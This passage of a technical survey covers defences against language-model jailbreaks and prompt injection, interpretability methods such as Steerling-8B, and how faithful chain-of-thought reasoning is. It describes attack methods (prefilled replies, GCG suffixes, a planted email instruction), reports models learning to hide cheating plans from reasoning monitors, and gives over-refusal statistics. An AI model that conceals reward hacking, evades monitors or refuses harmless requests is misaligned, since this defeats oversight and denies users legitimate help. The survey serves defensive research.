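The result supports the general idea but shows little about the size of the effect. If every $\sigma_i$ were 1, raising $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 1 would halve the fraction. Raising $\varepsilon$ only to 0.05, the value Fu and Wang used with real language models, would lower the fraction by less than one part in 100,000. Real models have different values of $\sigma_i$, and lowering the limit on the error doesn't guarantee a lower error.

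Developers can also combine the two kinds of attack. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes MixAT, which adds some attacks made of real tokens to continuous training and takes about as long as continuous training alone. The paper also cites a finding that training on added text of one length protects against much longer additions, so developers could train on short attacks, which take less compute.

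### Changing the internal activations

Latent adversarial training makes its changes deeper inside the model. Suppose $f_\theta$ is the part of the model that turns a prompt into internal values, called activations, and $g_\theta$ is the part that turns those values into a reply. The original version follows the formula of Mądry and colleagues, with the attack moved inside:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)} \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\varepsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\, y\big)$$

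This attack makes the safe reply $y$ less likely but has no particular harmful reply as its goal. Sheshadri and colleagues gave it one. In their targeted version, the attack is

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\varepsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\, \tilde y\big)$$

and the training program adjusts the parameters so that the model gives the safe reply even with $\delta^*$ in place. Their full loss also penalises the harmful reply. For example, suppose an unattacked model gives a refusal a probability of 0.9 and a harmful reply 0.05. The loss is $-\log 0.9 - \log(1-0.05)$, or about 0.16, so there is little left to learn. If the attack shifts the probabilities to 0.2 and 0.7, the loss rises to 2.8, and training has a weakness to correct.

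In the jailbreak experiments, they changed the activations at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, with a separate limit on straight-line distance at each layer. They altered only the positions belonging to the prompt, found the changes with projected gradient descent and chose the limit by trying several values. To preserve ordinary behaviour, they penalised Llama-3 for departing from its original answers to harmless requests. The table shows how often attacks succeeded, followed by two measures of usefulness:

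| Llama-3-8B | Original | Refusal training | With embedding and latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Request reworded by another model (PAIR) | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Attacker supplies the start of the reply | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Text added by automatic search (GCG) | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples of harmful answers, plus GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
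| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |
| Harmless requests answered | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |

Training took nine times as much computation as refusal training, while R2D2 took more than 6,000 times as much. But the last column combines latent attacks with embedding attacks, and Sheshadri and colleagues did not test embedding attacks alone on this model, so the table doesn't show how much the latent attacks added. The researchers also manually found prompts that still worked.

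The figures also depend on who or what judges the replies. A second grading program put GCG's success rate against the original model at 59.6%, compared with 19.7% from the first, but ranked the training methods similarly.

### More varied attacks

A targeted attack repeatedly pushes the model towards a prepared harmful reply, whereas real jailbreaks can draw out role-play, computer code or answers in another language. *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) drops the prepared reply. Its program learns up to 512 directions for pushing an early layer's activations, then measures the average shift that each push causes in a deeper layer. It looks for pushes whose effects are large, similar across harmful prompts, and different from those of the other pushes.

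It does this by maximising the nuclear norm, which measures the size of a whole table of numbers. If two pushes both cause the shift (1, 0), the norm is about 1.4. If one causes (1, 0) and the other (0, 1), the norm is 2, even though each shift is the same size. The program therefore scores higher for finding a new kind of misbehaviour than for repeating an old one. The model then learns to refuse harmful requests under all of these pushes and to keep its original answers to harmless ones.

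Chen and colleagues tested it with seven attacks and used a program to score how fully each reply complied with the harmful request. In the table, lower is better for the first three measures. The win rate is how often a judge preferred the model's answers over the original model's on ordinary requests.

| Model and training | Mean score, seven attacks | Request hidden in code | Needless refusals | Win rate |
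|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 29.4 | 23.3 | 5.6% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, targeted | 10.2 | 19.9 | 21.5% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, target-free | 4.1 | 6.3 | 12.5% | 48.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, original | 15.7 | 22.3 | 10.0% | 50% |
| Llama-3-8B, targeted | 6.6 | 19.2 | 38.4% | 46.3% |
| Llama-3-8B, target-free | 4.2 | 8.3 | 19.5% | 47.6% |
| Mistral-7B, original | 50.8 | 25.9 | 1.2% | 50% |
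| Mistral-7B, targeted | 12.7 | 22.8 | 4.7% | 47.0% |
| Mistral-7B, target-free | 5.3 | 8.9 | 4.2% | 48.5% |

On Llama-3, about two-thirds of the improvement over targeted training came from the attack that hides requests in code. This is consistent with the idea that the benefit comes from variety, as is a separate test in which training on the 64 most dissimilar directions worked as well as training on all 512. An attack in which another language model rewrites the request remained the strongest against Qwen and Mistral, with scores above 11.

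### Needless refusals and lost ability

Even the target-free method roughly doubled or tripled the rate at which models refused harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The true increase could be larger, because Chen and colleagues trained on other prompts from the same collection they used to measure it.

Some common tests don't reveal when a model refuses harmless requests. Developers often test safety with the formatting that marks a conversation, but run multiple-choice tests of ability without it. Xhonneux and colleagues found that a model trained with R2D2 did well on the multiple-choice tests but refused many harmless requests in conversation. It refused "Tell me a story" but answered when asked politely, and its response to harmful requests depended on phrasing in the same way. It had apparently learned to refuse the short commands typical of its training data.

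Fu and Wang measured usefulness by comparing each model's answers with those of an older reference model. Their table also includes ER-CAT, a version of continuous training based on their theory. It adds a penalty when the embedding step stretches some directions much more than others.

| Model | GCG success: original | CAT | ER-CAT | Win rate: original | CAT | ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
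| Vicuna-7B | 84.6% | 12.6% | 16.4% | 76.9% | 36.7% | 65.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6% | 7.4% | 7.6% | 91.0% | 15.8% | 29.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.0% | 23.6% | 15.6% | 86.7% | 67.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2% | 3.4% | 2.4% | 86.0% | 45.7% | 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2% | 20.6% | 16.8% | 91.1% | 77.1% | 74.1% |
| Gemma-2B | 41.8% | 18.0% | 16.0% | 64.0% | 41.8% | 40.4% |

Continuous training made Mistral much safer but nearly ruined its answers. A loss of two or three points on a multiple-choice test is therefore weak evidence of whether people would still want to use a model.

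ER-CAT helped Vicuna a great deal but left Llama-3.1 with much worse answers than plain CAT. Even its successes are hard to attribute to the theory, because Fu and Wang gave the safety part of the loss a weight of 0.5 in CAT and only 0.1 in ER-CAT, which could by itself preserve more of a model's usefulness. Changing the strength of the new penalty also made no consistent difference.

Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, found that latent adversarial training made three of four models safer than the add-on method they were studying could, but it has no setting to adjust after training. They also tested circuit breakers, a kind of fine-tuning that pushes the activations for harmful content away from their original values. This reduced fluency almost to zero on three of the models. However, they measured fluency on replies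 to harmful requests, where a garbled answer is unhelpful but safe.

### When only the first words change

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi and colleagues (2024) argue that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply. For example, if a model starts to comply with 90% of harmful requests and finishes 95% of the harmful answers it starts, it gives a harmful answer to about 86% of those requests. If training lowers the first rate to 1% but leaves the second unchanged, only about 1% of requests succeed, and the model looks safe. But an attacker who can supply the opening words of the reply skips the first step and succeeds 95% of the time.

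The results for the original Llama-3-8B fit this account. Plain harmful requests succeeded 8.6% of the time, and supplying the start of the reply raised the rate to 48.8%.

Qi and colleagues propose training on replies that begin harmfully and then switch to a refusal, so that the model learns to recover. They also propose penalising large changes to the probabilities of the first few tokens during later fine-tuning, because even harmless new examples can weaken a safe model's refusals.

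Arditi and colleagues also found in 2024 that refusal depends largely on a single direction in a model's activations, and that removing this direction makes the model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. Two of the methods that Chen and colleagues compared with their own remove the direction during training and teach the model to refuse without it. One of them, Deep-Refusal, removes it at random layers and token positions. Both methods resisted most attacks about as well as targeted latent training, and caused fewer needless refusals than it did on all three models.

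### Instructions hidden in data

Training a model to refuse harmful requests does little against prompt injection, because the hidden instruction may be harmless in itself. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise an email that contains an instruction to forward the user's other messages. Forwarding messages is a normal task. The assistant should ignore the instruction because it came from the email rather than from the user, but an ordinary language model receives the user's request and the email as one continuous sequence of tokens.

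Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, trained a model to rank instructions by source. The developer's instructions come first, then the user's, then any in web pages or the output of other programs. The model learned from examples to follow a lower-ranking instruction when it agrees with those above it, and to answer as if the instruction were absent when it conflicts. They report that the model became better at resisting attacks, even kinds left out of training, but also refused some requests needlessly.

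StruQ, from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley (2024), uses reserved markers to separate the user's instruction from the data. A filter deletes any such markers from the data so that an attacker cannot forge them. The researchers then fine-tune the model to follow only the user's instruction, using examples with other instructions planted in the data.

SecAlign, a successor from overlapping researchers, also uses the wrong answer. Let $y$ be the reply to the user and $\tilde y$ the reply to the planted instruction. Its loss compares how much training has changed the probability of each:

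$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_0(y\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{p_\theta(\tilde y\mid x)}{p_0(\tilde y\mid x)}\right)$$

Here $p_0$ is the model before this training, $\sigma$ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets the strength. Suppose both replies start with a probability of 0.4, and training raises the right one to 0.6. StruQ's loss for this example is $-\log 0.6$, or 0.51, regardless of the wrong reply's probability. With $\beta = 1$, SecAlign's loss is also 0.51 if the wrong reply is still at 0.4, but it is 0.15 if the wrong reply falls to 0.1 and 0.02 if it falls to 0.01. SecAlign's training therefore continues to lower the wrong reply's probability. Meta SecAlign (2025) applies the method to larger models that can use other programs.

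Strictly separating instructions from data can get in the way of legitimate work. A user who tells an assistant to carry out the tasks in a document wants it to follow the instructions there. The hierarchy allows this because those instructions agree with the user's, but the model then has to judge what the user intended, and an attacker can try to mislead it.

### Reasoning from written rules

The methods described so far teach a model what to answer but not why. Deliberative alignment, which Guan and colleagues at OpenAI described in 2024, teaches it the developer's written safety rules and how to apply them. First, a model that can reason at length receives each request with the relevant rules and writes out its reasoning before it answers. A second model, which also has the rules, scores the results, and the developers keep the best ones. They then remove the rules from the prompts and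 fine-tune the model on the requests, reasoning and answers, so it has to recall the rules itself. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards answers that comply with the rules.

If a user asks for something forbidden in a disguised form, the model might decode the request in its reasoning, name the rule that applies and conclude that it should refuse. A reader can check whether the model misunderstood the request or misapplied the rule, which is impossible with a bare refusal. In the final stage, Guan and colleagues gave the scoring model the answer but not the reasoning, so that training would not reward reasoning merely for looking good.

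Guan and colleagues report that their models resisted jailbreaks better and refused fewer harmless requests. But reasoning from rules depends on understanding the input. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) discusses earlier experiments by Zaremba and colleagues, in which longer reasoning brought the success rate of many text attacks close to zero. Longer reasoning helped far less against altered images, where the success rate of attacks on OpenAI's o1 fell only from 46% to 39% with the most reasoning tested.

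McDonald and colleagues then gave three models that accept both images and text a written rule to ignore any text in a picture. An attacker altered the picture by up to 16/255 per pixel value to make the model repeat a planted sentence. In a model without adversarial training, the attack succeeded despite the rule. In one with extensive adversarial training on images, adding the rule raised the attacker's loss after 300 steps from 12.4 to 21.1, making the planted sentence much less likely. The rule barely helped a model with lighter adversarial training. These figures come from only two runs each, and the rule was in the prompt rather than learned during training, as it would be in deliberative alignment. The results suggest that written rules add to the protection from adversarial training but cannot replace it, at least for images.

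## Can a language model be trained to explain itself faithfully?

A model trained to reason from written rules produces an explanation that anyone can read, but the training doesn't ensure that the explanation describes what led to the answer. To get faithful explanations, developers have tried building models whose calculations a person can inspect, relying on the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and training a model to report on itself.

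### Concept bottlenecks for text

In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024), Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues built bottleneck models for tasks such as deciding whether a review is positive or negative. They asked ChatGPT to list concepts for each category, which gave 208 to 476 concepts per task. A separate program then scored how similar each training text was to each concept. They trained a small existing language model to reproduce these scores in its concept layer, and a linear layer to choose a category from the reproduced scores.

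Before training, they also corrected the scores. The table shows accuracy with and without this step:

| Task | Ordinary fine-tuned model | Bottleneck, uncorrected scores | Bottleneck, corrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 94.6% | 90.1% | 94.1% |
| Sentiment of Yelp reviews | 97.8% | 93.1% | 98.1% |
| Topic of news articles | 95.1% | 90.1% | 94.5% |
| Type of encyclopedia entry | 99.2% | 98.3% | 99.3% |

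The correction closes nearly all of the gap by using the right answer. It sets a concept's score to zero unless ChatGPT proposed that concept for the text's true category. If "slow service" came from the list for negative reviews, its score is zero in every positive review, even one that complains about slow service. The concept layer therefore learns something close to the category itself, so high accuracy here is weak evidence that the predictions depend on what the concepts mean. De Santis and colleagues showed the same kind of leakage in an image method by using random words as concepts.

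To test faithfulness, Sun and colleagues asked people whether the texts that most activated a concept matched its name, which is a reasonable check on the name. They also asked which of two models gave the better explanation, which measures plausibility. They report average ratings 1.5 times as high as for earlier methods. Their largest bottleneck model, for generating text, was built on Llama-3-8B.

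### Steerling-8B

The company Guide Labs built concepts into a model of about the same size from the start of training. It announced the model in February (*Steerling-8B*, 2026) as the first interpretable model that can trace any token to its input, to human-readable concepts and to training data. The company's claim to be first depends on requiring all three at once, since smaller interpretable language models already existed. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, who also work for Guide Labs, present the technical evidence in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026).

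Just before a language model chooses a token, it holds a list of internal values $h$. It multiplies these by a fixed set of weights $W_y$ to get a score for each possible token $y$. Steerling splits $h$ into three parts, so the score splits too:

$$\text{score}(y) = \hat{k}\cdot W_y + \hat{u}\cdot W_y + \varepsilon\cdot W_y$$

The first part, $\hat k$, adds up named concepts. The second, $\hat u$, adds up concepts that the model learned without names, and $\varepsilon$ is the remainder. The token "goal" might get a score of 3.5, with 2.1 from the concept "football", 1.0 from unnamed concepts and 0.4 from the remainder.

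This sum is exact, as Madsen and colleagues stress, but only because they define the remainder as everything the concepts leave out. If "football" were attached to a useless direction that contributed −5, the remainder would be 7.5 and the total would still be 3.5. The explanation is therefore informative only if the remainder is small and the names are right, and training has to achieve both.

A language model first tagged 44 million passages of text to supply the concept names. Madsen and colleagues grouped the tags into about 33,700 labels, then trained a smaller program to apply them to the rest of the training data. Each label covers a whole passage, so the concept loss only requires the concept to appear somewhere in it. If the model gives "football" a probability of 0.2 at one token and 0.5 at another, the probability for the passage is $1 - 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.6$. Other terms in the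 loss train the unnamed concepts to reconstruct what the named ones miss and penalize overlap between the two groups. The training program also randomly deletes part of the remainder so that the model learns not to depend on it.

### Do the concepts explain the output?

Madsen and colleagues divide faithfulness into two parts. Causal faithfulness means that changing a concept changes the output by the amount the explanation predicts. Semantic faithfulness means that the concept's name describes it correctly and that the concepts together account for enough of the output.

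Concepts account for 87.6% of the token scores by their measure, and 89.3% after training on instructions. But this figure includes the unnamed concepts, which outnumber the named ones three to one. A model in which named concepts contributed 5%, unnamed ones 84% and the remainder 11% would score almost the same. Removing the remainder would automatically raise the figure to 100%, but they kept it because removing it in a smaller trial reduced the model's ability too much.

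There is moderate evidence that the names fit the concepts. A language model rated how well each concept's name matched the tokens that the concept makes more likely, giving an average of 3.81 out of 5. Nine human annotators saw lists of words typical of 100 concepts, and they found a recognisable idea in 55% of cases and judged 17% incoherent. Eight annotators then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing where the names came from. The automatic names averaged 3.98, names written by other annotators 3.50, and names belonging to similar but different concepts 2.72 or less. The human study shows that the library contains sensible names, but its word lists came from the labelled texts, so it does not test whether Steerling uses each concept as its name suggests.

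A more direct test is to push the model's internal values towards a concept and see whether the text changes. A language model scored the results from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept and for the quality of the writing:

| Method | Concept present | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Naming the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Pushing towards the concept | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
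| Pushing, after further training | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

In the first version of the model, the push damaged the writing. About a third of the concepts never became active however strong the push was, a failure that Madsen and colleagues link to rarer concepts. This happened even though the sum of contributions was exact, because the push acts on earlier layers and the sum describes only the last step. The researchers then trained the model to respond to such pushes. The later result therefore shows that people can control the model better, but is weaker evidence that the model uses those concepts when nobody intervenes.

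A forum post about *Steerling-8B* makes a related objection, that training a model's internal values to match labels could make it look interpretable without the labelled concepts affecting its decisions. The objection is too strong for the last step, where each concept does add to the score. But the concept layer comes after the rest of the network, which may already have determined the answer. In addition, most of the labels are topics, so if someone asks Steerling for the product of 17 and 24, a label such as "arithmetic" could be active and correct without showing how the model got its answer.

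The other two kinds of tracing are weaker than they sound. Steerling learned to write by filling in blanks, so it can handle a missing token. To measure a token's influence, Madsen and colleagues use integrated gradients, which move gradually from a blank to the real token. Training used only whole blanks and whole tokens, so the blends along this path are unlike anything the model was trained on, although Madsen and colleagues describe them as familiar to it. Replacing the token with a blank and running the model again would avoid this problem.

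The program searches the training data for passages that resemble the output, but Madsen and colleagues do not claim that those passages caused it. They argue that such a search is meaningful when it uses the model's own internal values, yet their index contains values from a different model, and a small trained network translates between the two. A reader who asks where a statement about lions came from will get similar passages about lions, but the model may have learned the fact from something else.

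### What the concept layer costs

The concept layer accounts for about 4% of Steerling's parameters. On seven tests of knowledge and reasoning, the base model averages 51.6%, while six open models of similar size average 57.8%. All six used 2 to 16 times as much computation, and Steerling beats two of them. The gap is larger after training on instructions, when Steerling averages 33.6% on six tests, compared with 45.4% for five other models.

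These comparisons cannot show how much of the gap comes from the concepts, because the models had different training data and Guide Labs did not train an 8-billion-parameter version without the concepts. Madsen and colleagues did train smaller models with and without the concept layer, and they conclude that it reduces performance only slightly, by an amount that does not grow with scale. They also say that the full concept library hurts the smallest models' performance, which makes improvement with scale look faster than it is. Their formula predicted a final loss of 2.61 for Steerling, fairly close to the measured 2.72. This makes their conclusion plausible, but a matched pair of 8-billion-parameter models, with and without the concept layer, would be a better test.

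They also report that all four of their interpretability measures improve with scale, but later training can undo some of the improvement. Training Steerling on instructions raised the overlap between named and unnamed concepts, which should be low, from 1.55 to 2.86.

In June 2026, Guide Labs opened an invitation-only preview of Clarity, a chat program that runs on Steerling. *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) describes a panel beside each reply that lists the reply's main concepts and similar training passages. Users can click on part of a reply to see its concepts. They can also strengthen or suppress a concept and compare the results. Guide Labs had not yet released a planned feature for tracing replies to the input.

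In one of the company's demonstrations, the model describes a computer scientist as a man. Suppressing the concept "Person-Role Nouns" makes the description gender-neutral. Plant and Guo say this should increase confidence in using the chatbot for hiring, but that does not follow, because suppression works partly by lowering the scores of words associated with a concept. It can remove gendered words from a description without changing how the model would judge a female applicant. The concept's name also does not refer to gender, so a user would have had to find the connection by trial and error.

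### Models with few connections

Another way to make the structure readable is to remove most of the connections. In an ordinary network, a neuron may receive values from thousands of others, too many for a person to follow. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained language models at OpenAI with most weights forced to zero, so each neuron has only a few inputs.

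They then looked for circuits, which are the smallest sets of components that can still perform a task. On simple tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with a similar loss. One task was to close quoted text in code with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. In the circuit for this task, one neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double. An attention component then copies the type to the end of the text, where the model produces the closing mark.

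In tests, a circuit could still do its task with the rest of the model removed, and removing only the circuit badly damaged the model's performance on that task. But the circuits are not complete descriptions, because making one more accurate requires more connections, which makes it harder to read.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tries to explain single weights. It finds that a large share of the parameters in sparse models can be explained, which is not true of ordinary models. That share includes the zeros, which need no explanation, but a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights could be explained too.

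Sparse models need far more computation than ordinary ones to reach the same ability. Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters, while Steerling has 8 billion. One possible way to address this is to train a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, using simple linear maps to convert each model's internal values into the other's. A person could then study a behaviour in the sparse model and check whether the ordinary one does the same thing, but the explanation would depend on how accurate the maps are.

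### Reasoning written before the answer

Many current language models produce a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning usually rewards a correct final answer, so any reasoning text that helps the model reach one becomes more likely, whether or not it accurately describes how the model reached that answer.

The text a language model writes can be part of its calculation, because the model reads what it has already written. For example, a model multiplying two long numbers may need to write down the intermediate results. But the model also passes internal values from one token to the next, and these can carry information that never appears in the text. Madsen and colleagues say that training creates no structural link between the text and the calculation. That seems right for questions the model could answer without writing anything, but too strong for problems it can solve only by writing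 out the steps.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested for omissions in models' explanations by giving the models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at a particular answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured it. If a model switched to the suggested answer when the hint was present, the hint had probably influenced it, so a faithful chain of thought should have mentioned it. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Further training with rewards for correct answers raised these rates at first, but they levelled off well short of 100%.

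This test doesn't require access to the model's internal values, but it can only detect influences that the researchers planted. A model that mentions a hint may still leave out something else. Models could also often answer the test questions without much reasoning, so the omission rate might be lower on harder problems, where the model needs to write out its reasoning.

Rewarding a model for reasoning that looks honest and sensible can make that reasoning less informative. Suppose a model gets 1 point if its computer program passes a set of tests, and loses 0.5 if a grader sees a plan to cheat in its reasoning. If honest work succeeds 30% of the time, it earns 0.3 points on average. Cheating openly earns 0.5, and cheating without mentioning it earns 1, so training favours concealment. In 2025, OpenAI researchers penalised a model for revealing such plans, and it learned to hide them and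 continued to cheat. Rewarding tidy reasoning could have a similar but milder effect, because a guess or a doubtful shortcut looks worse than a neat argument.

In September 2026, OpenAI said that it hides the chain of thought from its automated graders, as it had done in the last stage of deliberative alignment. This removes the direct reward for concealment. OpenAI also reported that monitorability, meaning how well someone can detect a model's misbehaviour by reading its reasoning, had fallen in GPT-6 Astra.

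### Training a model to report on itself

If researchers can measure what influenced a model, they can use the measurements as correct answers and train the model to report them. Li and colleagues did this in 2025. In one task, they removed part of the input, recorded whether the model's answer changed, and trained the model to say whether that part had mattered. In other tasks, the model learned to describe what an internal feature responds to, or to predict what would happen if researchers replaced some of its internal values.

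After training on tens of thousands of examples, the models did better than chance on new cases. Each model also learned to explain itself better than other models learned to explain it, even when the others were more capable. This suggests that the reports draw on something inside the model and are not just general guesses about how language models behave.

Plunkett and colleagues, also in 2025, used decisions instead of internal values. They fine-tuned models to choose between options, such as two flats, according to random preferences. One model might give a lot of weight to ceiling height and very little to distance from a park. The researchers estimated these weights from the model's choices and then asked the model to state them. Its answers partly matched the estimates. Training on correct reports improved the match, including for decisions outside that training. Because the preferences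 were random, the model could not have got them right by repeating what people usually want in a flat.

OpenAI researchers have also trained a model to disclose its faults in a separate report, called a confession. After its main answer, the model lists the instructions it had to follow and reports whether it followed them. A grader scores the confession only for honesty, and that score does not affect the reward for the main answer, so hiding a violation earns no extra reward. In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model misbehaved and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average.

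That figure is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well. The model would have confessed to about 91% of its violations if it misbehaved in half of the cases, but only 56% if it misbehaved in a tenth. A model also cannot confess to a mistake it hasn't detected, such as a false statement it treats as true.

### What a reader can check

Suppose a bank's model recommends refusing a loan because of the applicant's postcode, which it is supposed to ignore. In a weight-sparse model, an auditor could trace the connections from the postcode to the answer, cut them and see whether the recommendation changes. The auditor would not have to trust anything the model writes, but no sparse model is yet large enough for such work.

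With a model like Steerling, the auditor could recalculate each concept's contribution from the released parameters. If a concept about neighbourhoods contributed heavily, the auditor would have good reason to investigate. If none did, the postcode could still have affected the output through unnamed concepts or the remainder, or influenced the network before the concept layer. The auditor would also rely on Guide Labs' names for the concepts.

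A chain of thought might include only the applicant's income as a reason. An auditor who suspects that the postcode also mattered can change it and run the model again. The same experiment would check a trained self-report, but an auditor who has already run it no longer needs the report for that question. Self-reports would be most useful for choosing which of many possible influences to test first, and for that the auditor has to rely on how accurate the reports were in other cases.

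## Is building these properties in better than adding them afterwards?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that a bank with an opaque loan model should replace it with an interpretable one rather than add a separate program to explain its decisions. The added program is usually a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If the two agreed in every case, the bank could use the simple one and discard the original. If they agree in 90% of cases, the explanation is wrong for one applicant in ten. The bank could find those applicants by comparing the two models' answers, but matching answers would not show that the models relied on the same factors.

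Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that this model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. But race is correlated with age and criminal history, so a linear model can depend on race even when the tool it approximates doesn't use race.

Rudin also argues that interpretable models need not be less accurate, especially when the inputs are meaningful quantities such as age. One of her examples uses three rules to predict whether a person will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. On data from Broward County, Florida, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, which needs more than 130 factors.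 If staff enter 1% of those factors wrongly, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake.

This comparison does not show what a deep network could do, because experts designed COMPAS by hand, while an algorithm learned the three rules from the county's data. Rudin has better evidence from a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid. The learning methods differed by at most 1% in performance, but readable models helped the team find errors in the data, and correcting those errors improved the predictions significantly.

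Rudin's claim that explanations "must be wrong" applies to programs that imitate a whole model. A gradient, or an experiment that changes an applicant's postcode, can answer a narrower question exactly, but the answer may still leave out too much. For example, Rudin shows two attribution maps for one photograph of a dog, one for "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look almost the same.

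### The case for additions

*Interpretable machine learning for genomics* argues that interpretable models cannot adequately handle many real problems. It cites Watson and colleagues' argument that doctors must use whatever gives the best health outcomes on average, even if it is opaque. Rudin had not yet found a high-stakes task that needed an opaque model, but her examples come mostly from tabular data with meaningful variables. However, *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) says that most people never try to build an interpretable model, so the lack of a good one in some field is weak evidence that none is possible.

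*No silver bullet* objects that "interpretable" has no rigorous definition and that interpretable models need explaining too. Under Rudin's three rules, for example, a 19-year-old man with five prior offences would get the same prediction at any age, because he meets the third rule as well as the first. Yet the first rule makes his age and sex appear to be the reason for it.

The practical argument for adding defences afterwards is that developers can replace a filter without retraining the model or risking its other abilities. They can also combine a filter with the model's own defences. If the model refuses 90% of attacks and the filter independently catches 90% of the rest, only 1% succeed. But if the filter misses every attack that the model misses, it adds no protection and 10% succeed.

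### Certifying a finished classifier

Randomised smoothing needs a classifier that can cope with noisy images, which usually means training one. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) avoided this by putting a specially trained denoising program in front of an ordinary classifier. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) replaced that program with an existing diffusion model, an image generator that learns by removing noise, so it needed no new training.

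A diffusion model learns from images of the form $\sqrt{\alpha}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,z$, where $x$ is the original and $z$ is random noise. Dividing by $\sqrt{\alpha}$ gives the original plus noise of strength

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}}$$

so the program only has to choose the $\alpha$ that matches the noise used for smoothing. For $\sigma = 0.5$, that is 0.8. It then removes the noise in a single pass. Image generators normally take many small steps, but when the noise is strong those steps add invented details, which can turn the picture into something from another category.

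On ImageNet, this combination certified 71.1% of photographs at radius 0.5 and 54.3% at radius 1, compared with 57.0% and 44.6% for the best classifiers trained for smoothing. At radius 3, it certified only 13.1%, compared with 23.4% for the best of those classifiers. The paper claims a lead up to radius 2, but in its table a classifier trained for smoothing is slightly ahead from radius 1.5.

The ImageNet comparison was not matched, because the finished classifier had learned from extra data. A test on CIFAR10 used only that dataset for both the classifier and the denoiser:

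| Certified accuracy on CIFAR10 | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best classifier trained for smoothing | 71.0% | 60.4% | 52.4% | 39.8% |
| Finished classifier with denoiser | 70.6% | 55.7% | 40.0% | 26.1% |
| The same, after fine-tuning on denoised images | 76.7% | 63.8% | 49.5% | 36.4% |

With equal data, adding a denoiser without further training gives worse results at every radius than training for robustness from the start. After a little training on the denoiser's output, the added defence does better at the two smaller radii. The network sizes still differed, but all the figures are certified, so they don't depend on the choice of attack.

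The combination also certifies far more ImageNet photographs at radius 1 than LipNeXt, the two-billion-parameter Lipschitz network, which certifies 22.4%. But LipNeXt gives an absolute guarantee in one pass. Carlini and colleagues processed 825 small images per second, so the 100,000 noisy copies needed for one CIFAR10 certificate would take about two minutes.

### Cleaning the input

Purification adds noise to an image and then uses a diffusion model to remove it, in the hope of removing any attack too. It gives no certified guarantee of robustness, so how far we can trust it depends on how well people have tested it. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) found that an attack that doesn't use gradients did less damage than AutoAttack, and concluded that the defense did not work merely by hiding gradients.

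Later attacks did much more damage. On a common CIFAR10 network with a limit of 8/255, *DiffAttack* (2023) reduced robust accuracy from 70.64% to 46.88%. *ADBM* (2024) retested the original method on 512 images and measured 45.83%, while its designers had reported 71.29%. By comparison, *AMRM-Pure* (2026) lists 61.51% under AutoAttack for an adversarially trained network of the same design as the one in *DiffAttack*. These results come from different attacks, which is reasonable because each defence needs an attack that suits it. Purification also runs a diffusion model for every submitted image, while adversarial training needs its extra computation only once.

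One reason for the early optimism is that attackers have to calculate a gradient through many denoising steps. They often avoid this by assuming that the purifier leaves the image unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that this shortcut works for blurring or JPEG compression but fails for diffusion models, which noticeably alter even clean images. A failed attack can therefore make a purifier look more robust than it is. In *Keep It Real* (2025), one attack on a purifier took about 2,000 hours of GPU time and left accuracy at 69%, while another ran on two GPUs for two days and reduced accuracy to about 20%.

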